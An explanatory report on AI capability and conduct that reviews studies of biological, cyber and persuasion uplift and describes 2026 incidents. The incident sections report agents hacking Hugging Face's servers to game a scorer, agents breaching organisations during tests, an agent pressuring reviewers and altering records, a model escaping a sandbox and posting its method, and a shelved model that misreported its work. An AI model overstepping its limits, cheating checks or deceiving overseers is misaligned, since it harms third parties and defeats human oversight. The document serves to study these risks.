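A superintelligence would also change the danger that people pose. If it obeyed whoever used it, it could give many users the power to end civilisation, so it would add far more than one dangerous actor. If it had good goals, it might stop some of the people who already had that power. Sotos rejects rushing to build a benevolent superintelligence for protection, which he calls "the pinnacle of hubris". He also doubts that single-field AIs used for defence could keep up with those used for attack. Microbes can spread before anyone develops a countermeasure, repairing life takes deeper knowledge than damaging it, and defenders have to prepare for every attack because a single success is enough.

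### Whether savants arrive first

Sotos argues that extraordinary biology software must exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology. This doesn't quite follow, since an AI could become superhuman at biology and everything else at about the same time.

Recent experience supports him only in part. Some dangerous skills have appeared in general models without anybody setting out to build a specialist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believes that any skill its Sonnet 5 model has at cyberattacks "likely emerges from its general capabilities". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes a case where a general model made a specialist. With only high-level human input, Mythos 5 trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*, despite being a hundredth of its size.

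These general models are still very uneven in ability, so partly superintelligent systems seem to be arriving before fully superintelligent ones. But unlike the narrow software Sotos had in mind, they give anyone who misuses them a capable general assistant along with the dangerous skill.

### Biology

In the formula, a savant does harm mainly by increasing N, the number of capable people. Doubling N from 3,000 to 6,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 116. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps people who couldn't otherwise do the work.

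In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

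Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results make a large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely and a modest one quite possible.

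The novices' results also show a problem with the idea that a person can fill a savant's gaps. Sotos depicts the pair as having the savant's best skills at full strength. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong answers in one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to spot them. The work also required practised manual skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

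Trained people seem to gain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In June 2026 the company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

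Its strongest piece of evidence about CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. All six teams used Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than every specialist team, and they did it in 16 hours. The graders estimated that such plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

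Only six teams took part, and none worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate. The teams also didn't carry out their plans, so they didn't face the difficulties that defeated the novices. Anthropic found the model weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, and in its chemistry tests more expert users benefited more. Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models in the novice trial, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that AI currently does more to widen what trained scientists can do than to turn beginners into scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic again placed a newer version, Mythos 5.1, above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

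All of these tests used general models that are strong in biology. Specialised biological models, which can help design proteins and organisms, are much closer to what Sotos means by a savant. For these models, researchers have mainly produced ways of classifying the risk. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on getting AI to refuse dangerous biological requests, describes an index from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND that assesses tools by capability, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its risk tiers on what a tool can do, who can get it and how bad the consequences could be. Under this approach, the same tool can be a routine risk in a drug laboratory and a serious one when someone else has it. But the tiers are rules of thumb and don't measure how much a malicious user would gain. A trial like the one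 with novices, run with a specialised model and trained biologists, would test the argument about savants more directly.

### Cyberattacks

A person has much less to contribute to a cyberattack, because all the work happens on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an intruder needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

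A month later, AISI reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview is unique, but it also means that more people could gain access to this level of skill.

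The testers acted as the criminal partner by giving the model access to the network and telling it to attack, so they didn't test whether agents would attack without being asked. The simulated companies had no staff fighting back, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had gained access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

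So a malicious person with access to a poorly protected network may now need little technical skill of their own to attack it. This is the clearest support for the claim that a human and a savant are dangerous together. One such attack would still do far too little damage to end civilisation. Sotos lists the loss of internet-connected systems among his existential threats, but calls it debatable because civilisation managed without them in 1995.

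### Persuasion

Words are a peripheral system too, and AI is now more persuasive than skilled people in at least one setting, text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a chat with a human or an AI. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, except for those who were ordinary members of the public.

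| Human persuaders | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

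The last row of the table suggests that the AI won because it wrote faster and at greater length, not because it understood people better. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People mostly couldn't tell them apart. A user with a dishonest cause could therefore get much of the AI's persuasive advantage, and so could a company that decided which positions its model would argue for.

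However, most of the effect faded. When the researchers asked people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted with a stranger for around 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from the public. Persuading a laboratory worker or a bank employee to break the rules would be a very different task, with far more than £1 at stake.

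### Whether breadth makes misuse easier

The AI in each of these experiments was a general model that was also strong in a dangerous field, so the results don't isolate what the narrow skill contributed. Anthropic reports that testers praised Mythos 5 for planning, procurement and documentation as well as for science. A person with only a protein-design program has to supply all of those skills themselves. More people can use the same design skill when a broad model has it, so breadth increases the risk of misuse.

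Breadth also makes it possible for a model to refuse, because a general model can consider what a request is for, while a program that only scores molecules can't tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. Anthropic also uses safeguards outside the model. Fable 5, the version it released to the public, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but separate classifiers look for requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, which Anthropic's apps then pass to a weaker model. This works only while the company controls the model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

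For this reason, Sotos's practical advice is more convincing than his formula. He wants governments to restrict the peripheral systems, as the United States has done for decades with its nuclear weapons controls. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar safeguard in biology, where companies that make custom DNA screen orders for known pathogens. Such barriers work against a terrorist with a savant and might also work against a superintelligence. Even a brilliant plan may need physical things that take a long time to make, and Sotos points out that people could use the delay to stop it.

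## How agents with great skill and poor judgement cause harm

An AI agent that is much better at carrying out plans than at judging them can do serious damage even when a well-meaning owner gives it a harmless task.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on its computers. An agent of modest skill finds a large locked archive, can't open it, and asks someone what to do. An agent with superhuman computer skills gets past the lock and deletes the company's only copy of its tax records. The second agent's judgement may be no worse than the first's, but the lock kept the first from making the same mistake.

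An agent needs judgement to know when not to use its skills. If it becomes more skilled and its judgement stays the same, it will be able to attempt more things whose consequences it can't weigh. For example, passwords and access rules protect people partly because most of those who would misjudge a situation can't get past them, but a highly skilled agent might be able to.

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, uses the term "incompetence gap" for the difference between what a system attempts and what it does reliably. This gap can cause more harm even as a system improves. An agent that fails at 10 percent of 100 jobs will fail 10 times. If its successor fails at only 1 percent but its owners trust it with 2,000 jobs, it will fail 20 times, probably at more important work. Broader competence therefore reduces the harm from error only if reliability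 improves faster than the number and importance of the jobs grow.

An agent might overstep because it doesn't know its limits. For example, it might mistake a real company's computers for part of an exercise, or overestimate its own skill. Better understanding would help with that. But an agent might also know it is overstepping and continue. The problem would then be its goals, and greater competence might only help it get further. Three incidents from 2026 provide some evidence about which of these happens in practice.

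### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they got online anyway and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

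OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI described the internal model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop.

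The agents' persistence was a problem because some tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat because they couldn't succeed honestly.

The agents soon worked out the flags, but a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to believe that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of the agents attacked a company, largely because they wanted to get past that check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, and according to METR the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

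METR used AI tools to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. Many agents had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
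| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The tools classified about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report instead emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that its staff didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, so it's uncertain which motive was more common. But both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test, and neither claims that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

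The agents' reasoning gives much clearer evidence of whether they knew what they were allowed to do. The instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

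The attack was therefore mainly a case of agents knowingly overstepping. Their mistake about the scorer explains why they went to Hugging Face, but correcting it wouldn't have made them honest. An agent that knew how OpenAI scored the test could have submitted its flag without attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have been misled about what its models could do.

Some of METR's examples suggest that the agents could weigh risks and benefits but gave outsiders' interests very little weight. One agent had prepared an experiment that might have taught the others about the scorer. It estimated the chance that the experiment would make it fail its own task, decided the benefit was too small, and cancelled. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing to help their peers. But the harm to Hugging Face rarely changed what the agents did. This is evidence against blaming poor judgement on the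 grounds that the agents may have known the attack was out of scope without appreciating how serious it was. The evidence is limited, because these are a few examples that AI tools picked out of a huge record.

There were exceptions. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third, which had gained access to someone's email account, asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher to request data. Another agent on the board vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the third agent obeyed.

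This last exchange is hard to explain by bad goals alone. The agent understood that it needed permission, but it asked other agents that were also breaking the rules. With better judgement about who had the authority to give permission, it might have asked a human at OpenAI. Yet METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people to the misbehaviour, and none of them did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

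OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one training run went on. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists the main causes OpenAI identified, including cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and agents "adopting goals from one another".

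After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The model was no more capable in that setting, so behaviour can improve greatly without greater ability. But the result doesn't fully show whether the model better understood its limits or was more willing to respect them, because clearer instructions can have both effects.

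METR's evidence is also weaker because its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, which were extremely long, even though agents using the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, which may have made those agents look better than they were. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

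### Tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. Both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributed the breaches to evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

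A badly configured test makes an honest mistake more plausible. If a model has good reason to think that every computer it can reach is part of the exercise, it may attack a real company without knowing that it has overstepped. In that case, a better understanding of its situation would prevent the harm. But the same configuration error could give an opportunity to a model that knows the difference and doesn't care. Only evidence of what the model believed at the time could show which explanation is right, so the fact that three organisations suffered breaches doesn't favour either side.

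AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing seven models' hacking skills with live internet access. It found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that 17 of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's public statement describes a single hacking challenge, but its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), refers to two.

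In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent with a false identity tried to pressure a software project's human reviewers, and their AI coding tools, into running malicious code. When somebody questioned what it had done, the agent changed earlier records and considered continuing under another identity, according to a CNN report cited in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the person it had targeted rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

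It is less clear here than at OpenAI whether the agents had been told their limits. AISI deliberately gave them internet access, and Out-Law reports that nobody explicitly told them which uses were forbidden. But OpenAI said that its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways that the test's instructions prohibited. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different instructions. If OpenAI is right, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a rule it had been given; if not, it had to infer what the testers would accept.

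Mythos 5's behaviour looks more like deliberate wrongdoing. An agent that changes the record after someone questions it probably expects that person to object to what it did. But this doesn't prove that the agent thought the person was real, because deceiving a simulated opponent might be a legitimate move in a hacking exercise. AISI's paper describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open what the agent took them to be.

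If Mythos 5 thought its targets were simulated, being better at telling tests from reality would have protected them. If it knew they were real, it already understood what mattered, and greater social skill might have made its pressure more effective. Of the three incidents, only the one at Hugging Face has enough published reasoning to show that many agents knew they were overstepping.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

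The Hugging Face agents worked towards a recognisable goal for days, but many AI failures look more like accidents. A model may give a wrong answer, then a different wrong answer when someone asks again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI with such inconsistent errors a "hot mess", and distinguishes it from one that always errs in the same direction, which may be pursuing the wrong goal. The paper studies which kind of failure becomes more important as models improve and take on longer tasks.

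They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which gives the share of the error that is inconsistent. At zero, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 100 percent, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

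Suppose two AI systems should each prescribe 10 milligrams of a drug. Each gives one of two doses, equally often.

| System | Doses (mg) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 13 or 17 | 15 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| Larger | 9 or 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The smaller system's average dose is 5 milligrams too high, which contributes 25 to its squared error. Each of its doses is 2 milligrams from that average, so its variance is 4. The larger system has the same variance, but its average is only 1 milligram too high. It is far more accurate and no more erratic than the smaller system, yet variance makes up 80 percent of its squared error, compared with 14 percent for the smaller system. A clinic could reduce the scatter by averaging several independent prescriptions, which would bring the larger system's dose close to 11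 milligrams but leave the smaller system's near 15.

Hägele and colleagues applied the idea to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the researchers usually collected at least 30 responses to each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, because those answers can't be measured as distances from a target.

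The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This is partly because difficult questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably less consistent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed about the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models were still more accurate overall.

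A simpler experiment helps to explain why more capable models could make less consistent errors. The researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a steady path there.

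Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. If they are right, an AI with bad goals is less likely to succeed than we would expect from its individual skills. A takeover would probably require a long series of actions, and an agent that drifts from its goal after a few days would be bad at carrying one out, even if it were superhuman at every step.

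### Whether inconsistency makes AI safer

The share of error from variance doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. An agent that deletes a hospital's records by accident does as much damage as one that means to. Rare failures also become likely when people run a system many times. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8 percent of AISI's runs. If every future run had that chance independently, 10 runs would have a 57 percent chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. This is only a rough illustration, because the risk varied among the seven models and most of the actions came from one of them.

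Hägele and colleagues themselves raise a more serious problem. Bias can arise because a model hasn't learned the objective it was trained on, or because that objective differs from what people wanted. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they think there was little of the second kind of bias. As models improve, variance and failures to learn the objective should both shrink. If the objective is wrong, a capable model will then pursue it consistently, and most of the remaining error will be bias. OpenAI's finding is similar, because its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

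Inconsistent actions can also serve a consistent goal. The agents on the message board tried to replace their practice programs, alter their own records and break into another company. They might count as incoherent under a measure that compared only their actions, but they did nearly all of this to get a passing score. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that hidden goals are hard to extract and that bias isn't well defined for open-ended tasks without a known right answer.

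Their tests also treat each attempt as separate, but the agents at OpenAI read one another's messages. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90 percent joined it. Hundreds had been working on other projects until one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another posted a working copy of the method. When agents communicate, an accidental discovery by one can change what all the rest do. Averaging many attempts doesn't cancel mistakes that agents copy from one another, as it does independent mistakes.

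At OpenAI, agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Long reasoning made errors less consistent in the Hägele experiments, but here it gave agents more time to discover the same forbidden way of working. The two findings are compatible because the experiments measured how much answers varied, while OpenAI measured how often agents took part in one kind of misbehaviour.

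The inconsistency may not last either. The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025, and Hägele and colleagues expect methods that correct errors to make models more coherent. Letting models reason more already made errors slightly more consistent in every model they tested this way except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent, but an agent usually can't do that with real-world actions because it can't undo the first one and try again.

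If broader competence makes agents more reliable, it should prevent many accidents, but it would also help agents that knowingly do wrong. When METR's study period ended on 13 July, the agents at OpenAI still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Several had crashed their own runs during risky experiments, and others had wasted effort on confident predictions that turned out false. More reliable agents with the same aim would probably have made fewer of these mistakes and come closer to succeeding.

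## Whether more capable models have behaved better

If broad ability brings good conduct, each generation of AI models should behave better than the last, because each has been more capable in almost every other way. The companies that build the models publish most of the evidence, usually in system cards, which are long reports on a new model's test results.

Anthropic's system cards mostly report progress. In late 2025, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. It judged Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to be more capable and about as well behaved, though some kinds of misbehaviour had increased. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, showed a clearer improvement. Anthropic found that attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and that deceptive behaviour had also fallen by more than half. In September,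 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the new model had the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests models in thousands of simulated scenarios.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Mowshowitz judged that model about as aligned as its predecessors, but slightly riskier because it was a more skilled agent. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model, but it then shelved a more capable successor because that model behaved worse.

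Even among Anthropic's models, the most capable hasn't always behaved best. Anthropic's capability score, which combines many benchmarks, was 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 behaved best on the audit, followed closely by Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5 behaved worst. The capability scores are too close to rank the models with confidence, since the plausible range for Mythos 5.1 is 158 to 169. Anthropic also reports differences in both directions that the overall audit result doesn't show.

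| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Cooperating with misuse | More |
| Accepting claims of permission that it can't check | More |
| Bypassing the need for human approval | Slightly more |
| Trying to reach resources outside its test environment | About the same |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Less |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Less |
| Using leaked answers without telling the user | Less |

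Some of these differences suggest that Mythos 5.1 is more obliging. It follows limits better, but it also complies with more requests that people shouldn't make. Opus 5.5 behaves similarly as an agent. Anthropic reports that, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. A model can therefore pose less risk from its own goals while becoming easier to misuse.

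### How the best-behaved model could pose the greatest risk

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and those guides can take them to more dangerous places.

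A more capable model can do more damage if it does something its users don't want, especially if it is very good at breaking into computers. Its work is also harder to check, because it often solves problems in ways an ordinary user would find hard to follow. And because it usually succeeds, people give it more freedom and watch it less. As with the incompetence gap, better conduct reduces the total harm only if it outpaces the growth in both use and the damage each misdeed can do.

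An Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, and the model stopped all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. It believes they were attempts to finish a task by unwanted means, and it found no sign of a hidden goal.

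Two other results complicate the claim that Mythos Preview was better aligned. When outside testers started it partway through a conversation in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Early versions of Mythos Preview also competed more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when told to pursue only one goal.

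Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) breaks the risk into the chance that Mythos Preview attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Even early versions of Mythos Preview seemed safer than Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated the model's inclinations, so Anthropic attributed the increase to greater ability and the new uses it made possible. In terms of the break-even condition, Anthropic considered the new model less likely to have bad goals but more dangerous overall. The rating is a judgement, since Anthropic put no probabilities on either factor, and it leaves out honest mistakes and misuse.

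### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk rating rose over the summer of 2026, while its audit scores improved.

| Date in 2026 | Subject of the rating | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
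| August | Risk report | Low |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026), after Opus 5 and before Opus 5.5. The company explains that it had become less certain after its models breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, though it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating. A new model's conduct didn't prompt the change, so the table isn't evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

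That uncertainty affects every comparison that relies on the audit. Anthropic says outside evaluators caught the recent incidents, which its internal evaluations had missed. It also acknowledged that its audit had little coverage of very long tasks and of groups of agents working together, the conditions in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents by the time it tested Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still got the best scores, and the added tests make those scores more convincing than earlier ones, but Anthropic left the rating at "low".

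Outsiders have had limited means of checking these ratings. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions.

### GPT-6 Astra and the successor that OpenAI shelved

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given difficult or impossible tasks goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, both without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In realistic office and browsing tasks, OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get around controls.

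AISI got a very different result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task's scope. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra sometimes went out of scope even when the testers had made the limits explicit. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving such findings out of its launch announcement.

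Both results can be accurate. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it had just spent weeks studying, and a company is likely to fix that kind of failure before others it knows less about. The AISI figures also count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. If Sol had tried as often as Astra but succeeded only about a fifth as often, the figures would look the same. In that case, Astra would have become more capable without becoming more willing to break the rules, though the difference would matter very little to the people who maintain the software.

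Another AISI result is better evidence of how inclined models are to misbehave, because it counts attempts. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Sol tried in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When testers asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done. Sol and Mythos Preview come from different companies, so the gap between them may reflect training more than ability.

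GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a more capable model behaving worse. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says it had improved at complex tasks and was less "lazy", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is finished. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and stay within its limits.

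An agent that gives up easily will rarely break a rule to finish a job. If training makes it more persistent, it will meet more situations in which breaking a rule would help, so it has to respect rules more just to behave as well as before. OpenAI doesn't yet know what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and reward the correct behaviour in further training. Keeping the base model suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the underlying ability caused the problem.

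The decision also shows why released models are a biased sample. Companies hold back at least some models that behave badly, so someone who compared only released models would count GPT-6 Astra as an improvement and never see GPT-6.1 Astra. This selection may explain part of the apparent link between ability and good conduct.

### Models that recognise tests

Good test results are weaker evidence if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one training run.

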